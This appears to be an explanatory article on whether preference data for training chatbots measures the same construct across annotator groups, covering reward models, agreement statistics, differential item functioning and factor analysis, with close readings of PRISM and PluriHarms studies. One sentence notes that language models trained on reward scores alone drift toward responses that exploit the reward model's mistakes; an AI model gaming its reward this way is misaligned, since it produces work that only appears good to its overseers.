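# Testing whether preference data measures the same construct across annotator groups

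## What does preference data measure, and what is measurement invariance?

Preference data consists of judgments about text written by a language model. An annotator, usually a paid worker and sometimes a second language model, either rates a single response or picks one of two responses to the same prompt. Developers use these judgments to train chatbots to be helpful and to avoid harm. They generally pool everyone's judgments, as if all annotators had judged the same thing. Specialists in psychometrics, the statistical study of tests and questionnaires, would want to check that different groups of people had judged the same thing, a condition they call measurement invariance, before comparing or combining the groups' answers.

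### How judgments become a training signal

Ratings place one item at a time on a scale. Annotators for PluriHarms, a dataset of harm judgments, rated how harmful each prompt was from 0 to 100. Pairwise choices record which of two responses an annotator prefers, without a scale. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments of answers from many models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. An older model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The record contains the prompt, the preferred response and the other one, but it doesn't show whether the annotator was rewarding accuracy, caution or length.

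Developers then fit a reward model to many thousands of such records. They take a trained language model, remove its final output layer and put in its place a layer that produces a single number, the response's score. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects scores to choices. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A chosen over B) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))]

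which is the same as saying that the log-odds of choosing A equal s(A) − s(B). Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, the odds are e to the power 1, or about 2.72 to 1, and the probability of choosing A is 2.72/3.72, about 0.73. Add 10 to both scores and the probability is still 0.73. Choices therefore fix only the differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues point out, and the zero point is arbitrary.

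Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. If an annotator chose A, the pair contributes log 0.73, about −0.31, to the total log probability, which the developer wants to maximise. Widening the gap between the scores from 1 to 2 raises the contribution to about −0.13. The same parameter changes can lower the contributions of other pairs, so the fitted scores are the ones that give the highest total over the whole dataset.

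In the last stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, because training on the score alone tends to favor responses that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes. Some newer methods, most notably direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on annotators' choices, using the same formula.

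The formula has one score per response and no term for the annotator. Under the model, any two people who compare A with B have the same chance of choosing A, so any disagreement between them is due to chance. In *Position*, a paper on whether annotators' answers are preferences at all, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) list what developers take for granted: that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. As an example of how this can go wrong, they note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. All three answer sincerely, but the reward model is trained on their answers as if they measured the same property.

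How a developer should respond to disagreement depends on its cause. Personalising the chatbot may make sense if people want different things from it, but if they have read the question differently, Ghafouri and colleagues would fix the question. They also grant that many annotation tasks probably meet the assumptions well enough, especially when the responses clearly differ in quality. The South African president example is presumably one of these. They expect problems with emotional support, political neutrality and harm. Training on answers that a computer can check, such as code, may reduce the role of human judgment over time, but preference judgments remain central in safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

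### Constructs and the definition of invariance

Helpfulness is a construct, a property that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from answers to questions. Here the questions are the ones annotators answer about a response, such as "how harmful is this?" A statistical model represents the construct as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that it treats as the cause of the answers. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field, illustrates this with attitudes toward immigration. A survey might measure them by asking people whether they agree that a country should welcome immigrants, that it should support them on arrival, and that it should encourage them to come. The latent attitude explains why people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. Variation in the answers that the attitude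 doesn't explain counts as measurement error.

In a survey, the construct is an attitude of the person answering, whereas in annotation it is usually taken to be a property of the response being judged, and the annotator is more like an examiner marking an essay. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) took this approach in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. They had 11,143 annotators answer ten questions about social media comments, on matters such as respect, insult, dehumanisation and violence, and used the answers to estimate one hatefulness score for each of 50,070 comments.

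The formal definition covers both arrangements. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, writes it as F(x | w, v) = F(x | w), where x stands for the observed answers, w for the latent variable and v for the attributes that sort people into groups, such as sex, age or ethnicity. F is the probability distribution of the answers. For annotation this becomes

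P(answer | construct level, group) = P(answer | construct level)

Measurement invariance means that once the level of the construct is fixed, knowing the annotator's group doesn't help predict the answer. Suppose that, for responses at a given level of harmfulness, younger annotators choose 4 or higher on a five-point scale 60% of the time. Invariance requires older annotators to do so 60% of the time as well, and the two groups must also match on every other answer and at every other level. If the older group's figure is 40%, invariance fails for that question.

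Invariance does not require equal averages. If two groups rate different batches of responses and one batch is worse, their mean ratings can differ widely even when invariance holds. Leitgöb and colleagues stress that invariance makes scores comparable, and that comparable scores need not be equal. Two groups can also have the same mean when the true levels differ, if a difference in how they use the question cancels the difference in what they are measuring.

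A finding of invariance also applies only to the groups compared. Meredith notes that a test may be invariant between men and women but fail once the researcher splits each sex by age. A researcher can therefore report that a preference dataset passed for particular groupings, such as age bands or countries, but cannot certify it as invariant in general. Psychometricians distinguish four levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before.

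Cross-cultural surveys supply the clearest cases where measurement invariance fails, because researchers can ask people afterwards what they had in mind. The survey methodologist Meitinger did this with a question from an international survey that asked how proud people were of their country's social security system. It was one of three questions meant to measure constructive patriotism, the kind of pride that rests on democratic and social achievements. In the United States, 68% of the usable replies concerned retirement benefits, which the Social Security Administration pays. In Spain, 72% concerned health care. German respondents, whose translation used a broader term for welfare-state benefits, gave a wide mix of answers. In Mexico, 39% of replies were about crime and public safety. One Mexican respondent who was "not proud at all" listed drug trafficking, robberies and police brutality.

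If a Mexican respondent takes the social security question to be about street crime, they and a German who is equally patriotic in the intended sense have different chances of answering "very proud", which measurement invariance rules out. The follow-up samples were small (96 usable replies from Mexico, 71 from the United States), so the percentages are rough, but the misreading itself is hard to doubt. Unusually few Mexican respondents skipped the original question, apparently because they didn't realize they had misunderstood it, so the problem could not be detected from the rate of missing answers. But a statistical comparison of the ordinary survey answers showed that invariance failed across the five countries at the level needed for comparing averages. The social security question seemed to contribute most to the failure, and the follow-up replies suggested that the misreading was the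 reason.

A question can be comparable across groups even when people associate different things with it, as long as those associations still relate to the construct. Meitinger found that people in the five countries also thought of different things when asked about pride in how democracy works, such as lobbying, corrupt politicians and free elections, but judged the question comparable because all of these bear on democracy.

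### Why agreement statistics do not test it

People who build annotated datasets check their quality, usually with a measure of agreement. A common one is Krippendorff's alpha, defined as 1 − D(observed)/D(expected). D(observed) is the average disagreement between annotators who judged the same response, and D(expected) is the average disagreement after shuffling all the ratings among the responses. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many teams read a high value as a sign of good labels. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) criticise this habit in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* because it treats every difference of viewpoint as noise.

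An invented example shows that alpha can be a poor test of whether annotators are judging the same construct. One annotator rates three responses 1, 2 and 3. Another rates the same responses 3, 4 and 5. Their ratings have the same order and spacing, but the second annotator rates every response two points higher. With squared differences as the measure of disagreement, D(observed) is 4. The average squared difference over all pairs of the six ratings is also 4. Alpha is therefore 0, the value expected by chance, although the two sets of ratings correlate perfectly.

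Real annotators also differ in this way. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, compares five-point ratings with pairwise choices. Annotators' mean ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings at the extremes of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Yet the rankings from each annotator's ratings correlated with the group's consensus at 0.71 to 0.87. Rankings from pairwise choices correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.78 to 0.92. Pairwise choices remove the effect of an annotator's general leniency, since it applies to both responses, but they don't correct for an annotator who is judging a different property.

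So a low alpha can coexist with a shared construct. Invariance can still fail in such cases, as it does if one whole group is two points more generous than another at every level of the construct. But that failure lies in how the groups use the scale, and a statistician can often estimate the difference and subtract it. Kennedy and colleagues do this with item response theory, a family of models that relate each answer to the latent variable, the question and, in their version, the annotator. They estimate a severity for each annotator, where a more severe annotator needs more hatefulness before giving a high rating. They conclude that annotators of very different severity should give different ratings to the same comment, which would seem odd to anyone used to alpha. They want each annotator to read the questions consistently, rather than all annotators to give the same ratings.

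High agreement doesn't show that the labels measure the intended construct either. Kennedy and colleagues observe that several annotators can agree on a biased assessment. If everyone in a pool marks comments as hateful whenever they quote a slur, even to condemn it, alpha will be high but the labels will measure the presence of slurs. Annotators can also agree because of which responses they are shown. Suppose half of them take "helpful" to mean informative and half take it to mean supportive. If the informative responses in their batch are also the kind ones, they will agree almost everywhere. They will disagree only on responses that are correct but cold, or warm but empty, so a dataset with few of those gives no sign that annotators interpret "helpful" differently.

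Asking the same annotator twice can reveal inconsistent ratings, but not a consistent misreading of the question. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who had scored an identical exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 at different times, which looks like the absence of any preference. But an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will pass every such test. Those answers are stable and sincere, but they measure something other than what the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that consistency checks alone cannot detect non-invariance, and that finding it requires comparing groups or interviewing people about how they understood the question.

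### Where the idea comes from

Educational testing and cross-cultural psychology arrived at the problem separately. Test makers were concerned with fairness. They considered a question biased if one of two equally able applicants had a worse chance on it because of their group, which is now called differential item functioning. Factor analysts, who study how answers to many questions are correlated, also worried early on about whether their results would hold from one population to another. In 1971, Karl Jöreskog gave them a way to fit one model to several groups at once and test which parts were equal across them.

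Meredith brought these concerns together in a presidential address to the Psychometric Society in June 1993. The definition quoted above comes from that address, though Meredith credits it to a 1989 paper by Gideon Mellenbergh. Much of the address concerns hiring and admissions, and Meredith argues that a selection test cannot be fair without a strict form of invariance. Researchers who compare cultures often cite a 2000 review by Robert Vandenberg and Charles Lance. *Measurement invariance of the center for epidemiological studies depression scale (CES-D)*, a study of elderly people in China and the Netherlands, reports that the review advised establishing invariance before comparing two groups on the same measure. Social scientists have been slow to follow this advice. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of the literature in which only a very small share of comparative studies had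 tested for invariance.

Researchers were late to apply the idea to machine-learning data, and did so first in work on hate speech. Kennedy and colleagues included annotator severity in their model in 2020. In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) explicitly tested invariance between annotators under and over 33, and the strictest level failed. The study was small, with 170 people judging two posts and only 27 of those people in the older group. In 2022, Sachdeva and colleagues used Kennedy's much larger dataset to examine whether annotators respond differently to comments about their own racial group. They believed that nobody had used item response theory in this way on machine-learning data of that size.

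Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, restate Meredith's definition for machine-learning readers to criticise giving language models human personality and intelligence tests. In that setting the model takes the test, whereas in preference data people judge the model's text. In both cases, a failed invariance test implies that either the instrument is flawed or the construct differs between the groups.

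## When does a difference in ratings show a difference in meaning?

Suppose older annotators give higher harm ratings than younger annotators do. It's tempting to conclude that the two groups mean different things by "harmful", but the gap could have any of at least five causes:

- The groups read the question differently. One takes "harmful" to mean dangerous, the other offensive.
- They read it the same way but hold different values. Both think of harm as damage to people, and one group counts humiliation as serious damage.
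- They differ in severity. The older group has a lower threshold for a high rating, whatever the response.
- Some annotators have no settled opinion, so their answers change from day to day.
- The groups saw different responses, and the older group's were worse.

Disagreement in real datasets probably comes from a mixture of sources. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts these sources into data, task and annotator, and adds that they interact. For example, different groups can read an ambiguous sentence in systematically different ways.

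### What each cause looks like in the ratings

In the invented table below, annotators rate how harmful four responses are, from 1 to 7. Each row shows one annotator, who represents their group. Group A's ratings stay the same throughout, while group B's vary with the cause of the difference between the groups.

| | Soup recipe | Rude joke | Polite advice with a wrong drug dose | Cruel prank that could injure someone | Mean |
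|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Group B, constant shift | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Group B, reordering | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Group B, scatter | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Same annotator, three days later | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

A difference in severity produces a constant shift, here two points on every response. The reordering is consistent with group B taking "harmful" to mean offensive, since the joke moves to the top and the politely worded dosing error drops. Both groups average 3, so comparing only the averages would not reveal the reordering.

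Scattered ratings can look just like reordered ones in a single session. The reordered ratings and the scattered ratings from the first session both correlate with group A's at 0.3. Three days later, the annotator with no settled opinion gives quite different answers (the two sessions correlate at about −0.26), whereas one who consistently reads "harmful" as offensive would give the same four ratings again. Averaging over many annotators also helps distinguish the two cases, because random answers pull the group's mean for every response toward the same value, while a misreading shared by the whole group still shows in the group's means.

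If a gap in ratings arises because the groups saw different responses, it should shrink when comparing only responses that both groups rated. Many preference datasets have few such responses. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people rate answers only in conversations they had started themselves, and the topics varied with who was asking. Older people talked more about elections and travel, and people in every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. In the researchers' example, if men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 has little information about them, men will appear to dislike GPT-4. The researchers also found clusters of people who asked practically the same thing, such as seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists. Differences between people persisted within these clusters, so topic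 is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although people who typed the same prompt could still have seen answers from different models.

Missing ratings cause a similar problem. One annotator in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) named a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 texts, and so appeared to read the texts in a radically different way. The blanks caused part of that apparent disagreement, and the annotator's choice of which texts to label may have caused some of it, but the two effects could not be separated using the data. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having all 100 annotators rate all 150 prompts.

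Different values and different readings are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because either can produce the reordered row. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who tells a chatbot about feeling tired. Three annotators agree that the chatbot should be accurate, refer people to experts and avoid frightening them, but they rank these principles differently and so prefer different replies. Their choices don't reveal the ranking, because the choices would look the same if each annotator had taken "better" to mean just one of the three. A developer could define harmful as "likely to injure someone" and ask again. If group B still puts the joke above the wrong dose, a misreading becomes less likely.

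Some datasets contain evidence of how annotators reached their labels. In HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, three annotators labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their label. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined posts on which annotators split between hateful and offensive. In 58.2% of the pairs who chose different labels, more than half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Muhumuza and colleagues infer that annotators read the post alike but set different thresholds for hate.

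This is decent evidence against careless reading of the post, but weaker evidence that the annotators understood the question the same way. Two annotators could highlight the same slur and choose different labels if one reserves "hateful" for attacks on protected groups and the other uses it for any intense hostility. Muhumuza and colleagues also had only three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, so they couldn't tell whether the thresholds were cultural or personal.

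Asking annotators about their disagreements can reveal causes other than a difference in meaning. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, annotators reviewed their own disagreements. Before the review, they had chosen identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside cases where they accepted both answers as right, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations of the comment itself. Two people can agree on what "toxic" means and still disagree about whether a remark was sarcastic.

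### Measuring the response or measuring the annotator

Whether the constant shift counts as an error depends on what the developer wants to measure.

One option is to treat ratings as measurements of the response, with the annotators as part of the instrument. If one group rates everything two points higher, the statistician treats that difference as an error and subtracts it. *Rating the Raters* (2026) takes this approach with the hate speech data that Kennedy and colleagues collected. It uses the human ratings to fix each comment's hatefulness score, then adds language models as annotators and places them on the same scale.

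The other option is to measure the annotator's attitude, such as sensitivity to harm. The responses being rated then serve as the test questions. The two points may now be a real difference between the groups, in which case subtracting them would discard a finding. Psychometricians call a true group difference in the construct "impact" (Wallin and Huang, 2026, *Differential Item Functioning*). They distinguish it from differential item functioning (DIF), in which people from different groups who match on the construct answer a question differently.

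The two readings require different tests of the same ratings. To measure responses, the researcher compares the groups' ratings of each response. An average gap between the groups is a difference in severity, and a gap that depends on the kind of response is differential rater functioning. In the table's shifted row, the groups differ in severity by two points. In the reordered row, there is no average gap, but group B rates the joke three points higher, the wrong dose two points lower and the prank one point lower.

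The researcher first matches annotators on their overall level, then looks for responses that matched annotators rate differently. An annotator from the shifted row has a mean of 5, so the researcher must compare that person with members of group A who also average 5. If those members also answer 3, 4, 6 and 7, no response shows DIF and the groups differ only in attitude. The reordered annotator already matches group A's mean of 3, so a direct comparison with group A shows the difference in how they rate the joke.

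Developers who train a single reward model have in effect chosen to measure the response, because the model gives each response one score. Li and colleagues asked people to rate harm by their own values and judgment, which is closer to measuring attitudes. A rude joke seems a fairly good test of attitudes, unlike a wrong drug dose. Harm includes both, so people can reasonably disagree about whether harm ratings should measure the response or the rater's attitudes. Developers have to choose before running the test, because its result can't show which choice is right.

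### Why a shift shared by every question is ambiguous

Even after that choice, the data leave one thing open. Take the second reading and suppose, for simplicity, that annotators only say whether each response is harmful. In the model that Wallin and Huang use, the log-odds that an annotator in group B calls response j harmful are

a_j θ + d_j + δ_j

Here θ is the annotator's sensitivity to harm, and a_j is how strongly the verdict on response j depends on it. The term d_j reflects how readily annotators in group A judge response j harmful, and δ_j is the amount added for group B alone, which is the DIF.

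Now add some number c to the sensitivity of everyone in group B, and subtract a_j c from each δ_j. The log-odds become

a_j (θ + c) + d_j + δ_j − a_j c = a_j θ + d_j + δ_j

which is what they were before. Every answer has the same probability as before, so the data fit both versions equally well, however many annotators the researcher recruits. In one version group B is more sensitive to harm. In the other it is no more sensitive, and something pushes up its ratings of every response, such as a translated scale on which "very harmful" sounds milder. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) reports that, for a closely related model with at least three questions and very large groups, this shift is the only ambiguity that remains. If the a_j may also differ between groups, the unit of the scale becomes ambiguous too.

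Some comparisons are still possible, because subtracting one response's DIF from another's cancels the shift if both have the same a_j. A researcher can therefore learn that group B treats the joke differently relative to the recipe, but not which of the two accounts for the difference. Even if all such differences are zero, as in the table's shifted row, every response could still be biased by the same amount.

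Researchers usually resolve this with an anchor, a response they have independent reason to believe works the same way in both groups. Setting the anchor's δ to zero determines c, but c will be wrong if the anchor's true δ is not zero. Wallin and Huang give an example with five questions whose true DIF values are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If the researcher mistakenly uses the fifth as the anchor, the values become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and group B's average on the construct rises by 0.8. The three unbiased questions now appear biased, the most biased one appears unbiased, and the model fits the data exactly as well as it would with a correct anchor.

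A researcher without an anchor can instead pick the shift that gives the smallest total DIF. In this example the total is 1.4 for the correct version and 2.6 for the mistaken one, so the rule picks the correct version. It does so because three of the five questions are sound. If one group reads "harmful" as "offensive", that could affect most of the responses, and then the rule may well pick the wrong version.

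This limit is less severe when the aim is to measure responses. If both groups rated the same responses, the researcher can estimate how much more harshly one group rates than the other, though not which group has the right threshold. If each group rated a different batch, a two-point gap could equally mean that one batch was worse. Li and colleagues gave annotators an example for each end of their scale, a question about the weather in Seattle for 0 and a request for help with child trafficking for 100. These examples give everyone the same end points, but each annotator still decides what deserves a 60.

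### Do annotators agree with themselves?

A difference between groups is easier to interpret if we know how often the same annotator gives the same answer when asked twice. Few preference datasets include proper repeats, and there is little evidence on this.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has one of the more useful tests of whether people repeat their own judgments. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own chat histories, where one answer drew on stored information about them and the other didn't. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better", which isn't far above the 50% expected by chance. With such a tiny sample,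 the overall figure could easily be off by ten points in either direction. But the researchers had picked pairs whose answers differed substantially, so these weren't especially hard choices.

If there are no ties, a person who picks their usual favorite with probability p each time makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. Two people with the same favorites and the same p would also agree only 68% of the time. So if two groups agree on 68% of such pairs, that is no evidence that they differ.

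How consistently annotators repeat their own ratings varies a lot by task. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026), a single annotator who unknowingly rated eight items a second time gave exactly the same score 54.2% of the time and came within one point 86.1% of the time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original. But agreement between annotators was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.37 for overall similarity). When people are this consistent individually but still disagree with one another, the disagreement is less likely to be noise, and it makes sense to ask whether they interpret "similar" differently.

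### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues have made the most sustained attempt to find unstable or absent opinions in preference data. They sort annotators' answers into four types, drawing on decades of survey research. In a 1964 study, for example, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same policy question at different times were nearly unrelated.

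| Type of answer | What is going on | Typical sign | Suggested handling | PRISM cases (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference and answers to complete the task | Large swings on content that gives no basis for a preference | Exclude or give less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Changes with wording | Ask better questions, interpret with caution | 14 |
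| Measurement artifact | The task went wrong, or groups read the question differently | Illogical ratings, or DIF between groups | Fix the question or screen annotators | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The annotator holds a real view, perhaps a loosely formed one | Mostly stable answers | Use for training | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues first looked for annotators who had rated two similar prompts, or the answers to them, at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. This happened in 19.9% of similar pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms. The PRISM rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted, since an appendix that draws on a much larger pool puts it at 54.9%. The PluriHarms figure is 240 of 673 observations, which come from seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, they judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. By their appendix's definitions, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent"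 observations went in the direction they considered correct. If those are not counted as inconsistent, the rate is about 20%.

The three PluriHarms pairs that a single researcher judged equivalent are a better test. An annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. But the average ratings of the two reactor prompts also differed by 15 points, which suggests that many annotators saw some difference between them.

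For PRISM, they narrowed the inconsistent pairs to 44 in which the same person had scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt, with gaps of 15 to 90 points. The table's last column shows how they classified each pair. An accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache got scores of 89 and 15 from one annotator, which they call a non-attitude. A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54, which they call a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

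They point out that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were non-attitudes, and that none of the subjective or value-laden cases were. This pattern is partly built in, because they used content type to classify the cases. They also selected the cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% share of non-attitudes can't be taken as the rate for PRISM as a whole.

Another problem is that some of the 44 cases may not be repeats over time. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, the annotator sees two answers from the same model side by side, and the two will sometimes be identical. Some of the cases look like this, including a reply to a thank-you message that refers to earlier investment advice. Giving identical texts different scores is still odd, but it isn't the same as changing your mind. In several of the published examples, one of the two scores is exactly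 50, which could also mean that the annotator left the slider at its midpoint.

### Are consistent annotators stricter about harm?

The last experiment measures how inconsistency affects pooled labels. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm and privacy. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected from random sets of that person's ratings. They treated annotators with low ratios as consistent. The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and mean harm rating was −0.65. They conclude that inconsistent annotators are systematically more permissive, and that filtering them out flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

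A ceiling effect could produce the same correlation, because someone who already rates most prompts in a theme near 100 has little room to vary. Dividing by the annotator's own variance corrects for this only in part, since the ceiling compresses ratings in the harmful themes much more than in the rest. For example, suppose one annotator rates five prompts in a theme 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and five other prompts 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A second annotator agrees about everything but rates 30 points higher, up to the limit of 100, so the theme's ratings become 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100, and the others run from 30 to 70. The variance within the theme divided by the variance of all ten ratings is 0.20 for the first annotator and 0.03 for the second. The second therefore looks far more consistent, even though the two differ only in severity.

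An annotator's ratings can also vary within a theme without being inconsistent. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that range from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful annotator should rate them differently, and one who gave every prompt 100 would look perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues report no check that rules out a ceiling effect, such as repeating the analysis without prompts rated near the top. The correlation may therefore reflect severity more than who has real opinions.

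The 18.6% also looks too high, because it seems to add two separate counts together. According to the appendix, the majority label among five sampled annotators flipped for 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%) when the sample came only from the consistent half, and for 11 when it came only from the inconsistent half. The analysis also lacks a comparison with a randomly chosen half, which matters because PluriHarms has many borderline prompts whose label could flip whichever five people were asked.

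Age, sex, race, education and politics explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. If that holds for better measures of stability, unstable answers will more often obscure a gap between demographic groups than create one.

Ghafouri and colleagues stress that consistency checks miss a misreading that an annotator repeats every time. The annotator in the reordered row of the invented table would pass every check, and the researchers' procedure would count those ratings as genuine preferences. Filtering for consistency keeps that annotator and removes noisier ones, which may make the gap between the groups look even more like a difference in values. DIF tests and interviews with 10 to 20 annotators could catch the misreading, but Ghafouri and colleagues include them only in the most expensive of their three levels of checking, which adds at least 50% to the cost of annotation.

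## How is a set of rating questions compared across groups?

When annotators answer several questions about each response, such as how dangerous, how irresponsible and how offensive it is, a researcher can check whether the answers are related in the same way in every group. The usual method, multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, starts from a model in which one construct, here harm, explains why the answers are correlated. The researcher fits the model to all the groups at once, then forces more and more of its parameters to be equal across groups and checks after each step whether the model still fits the ratings.

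### The model and its four levels

In the notation of Leitgöb and colleagues, each rating is

y_ipg = ν_pg + λ_pg η_ig + ε_ipg

The subscripts stand for case i, question p and group g. In a survey a case is a person, and in annotation it is one annotator's judgment of one response. η is the level of the construct. The intercept ν is the expected rating when the construct is zero, and the loading λ is the number of points the expected rating rises when the construct rises by one. The error ε is the part of the rating that the construct doesn't explain, and it averages zero.

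Researchers can't observe η, so they can't plot ratings against it. But they can observe the average rating on each question and the covariance of each pair of questions, which measures how far the two rise and fall together, and the model predicts both. If the construct has mean α and variance ψ in a group, the predicted average for question p is ν_p + λ_p α, and the predicted covariance of questions p and q is λ_p λ_q ψ. Researchers fit the model by finding the parameter values that bring these predictions closest to the observed averages and covariances.

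Testing whether the model fits a group takes at least four questions. Three questions supply nine figures per group (three averages, three variances and three covariances). Once the researcher gives the construct a scale by setting its mean to 0 and its variance to 1, the model also has nine parameters per group (an intercept, a loading and an error variance for each question). It therefore fits any three questions perfectly, or nearly so, and the fit is not evidence that the model is right. Four questions supply 14 figures against 12 parameters, so the model can fail. A single question supplies two figures against three parameters, and no amount of data will separate its intercept from the construct.

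| Level | What must be equal across groups | What the researcher may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which construct | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly the construct goes with other variables, such as a response's length |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Also the construct's average |
| Strict | Also the error variances | Nothing further |

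This account of what each level permits follows Leitgöb and colleagues, although other researchers dispute whether comparisons need all of these conditions. Most applied studies skip the strict level because errors average zero, so noisier ratings in one group don't change its average. Strict invariance still matters to anyone who uses individual ratings. Suppose two groups give a response 62 out of 100 on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of 10 in one group and 20 in the other. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an annotator in the first group has about a 4% chance of rating the response above 80, while an annotator in the second has about an 18% chance. Meredith's definition of invariance requires those chances to match, so scalar invariance alone doesn't satisfy it.

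### How groups that see equal harm can appear to differ

Suppose two groups rate the same responses from 0 to 100 on danger, irresponsibility and offensiveness. They see the same harm in each response, and the responses are split equally among harm levels of 20, 40 and 60. Group A's expected rating on all three questions is 10 + harm. Group B differs only on offensiveness. The table gives the expected offensiveness ratings for two versions of group B, one with an intercept of 22 instead of 10 and the other with a loading of 1.3 instead of 1.

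| Harm level | Group A | Group B, intercept of 22 | Group B, loading of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 42 | 36 |
| 40 | 50 | 62 | 62 |
| 60 | 70 | 82 | 88 |
| Average | 50 | 62 | 62 |

In both versions, group B's average over the three questions is 54 and group A's is 50. A developer who compared these averages would wrongly conclude that group B sees more harm. The higher intercept adds 12 points at every level of harm. The higher loading adds 6 points to the mildest responses and 18 to the worst, so it also makes group B look more sensitive to increases in harm.

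The averages show that the intercepts differ between the groups. If loadings and intercepts were equal, a real difference in harm would raise group B's ratings by the same amount on all three questions. The observed gaps are 0, 0 and 12, which no single difference in harm can produce.

An unequal loading makes some covariances differ between groups. Harm has a variance of about 267 here, so danger and irresponsibility have a covariance of 267 in both groups. Danger and offensiveness have a covariance of 267 in group A but 347 in group B. The metric model can raise group B's covariances only by making harm more variable in that group, which would raise all of them together.

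If the second version of group B also had an intercept of −2, its average would match group A's, but the unequal loading would still show up in the covariances.

### Judging whether a level holds

Forcing parameters to be equal never improves a model's fit to the data, so the researcher has to decide how much worse a fit to accept. The traditional measure is chi-squared, which summarises how far the model's predictions are from the observed figures. If the equalities imposed at a step are true, chi-squared should rise by about the number of parameters that step removes, known as its degrees of freedom. A much larger rise counts against the equalities.

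With large samples, this test rejects almost every equality constraint. Muthén and Asparouhov (2014), in *IRT studies of many groups*, analysed a 1999 civics test that 29,449 fourteen-year-olds took in 14 countries. Requiring equal loadings raised chi-squared by 1,331 on 208 degrees of freedom, and also requiring the equivalent of equal intercepts raised it by a further 11,375 on another 208. Both constraints were decisively rejected, which Muthén and Asparouhov attribute partly to the sample size. The excess of chi-squared over its degrees of freedom grows roughly in proportion to the number of people, so with enough people the chi-squared test will reject equality even when the difference is too small to matter.

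Researchers therefore also use indices that depend less on sample size, most often the comparative fit index (CFI). CFI is 1 minus the ratio of the model's misfit (chi-squared minus degrees of freedom) to the misfit of a baseline model in which no question is related to any other, so a perfect fit scores 1. In 2002 Cheung and Rensvold simulated comparisons between two groups, measured how 20 fit indices changed as they added restrictions to the model, and recommended the change in CFI as one of the three best. The common rule that CFI may fall by no more than 0.01 comes from that study.

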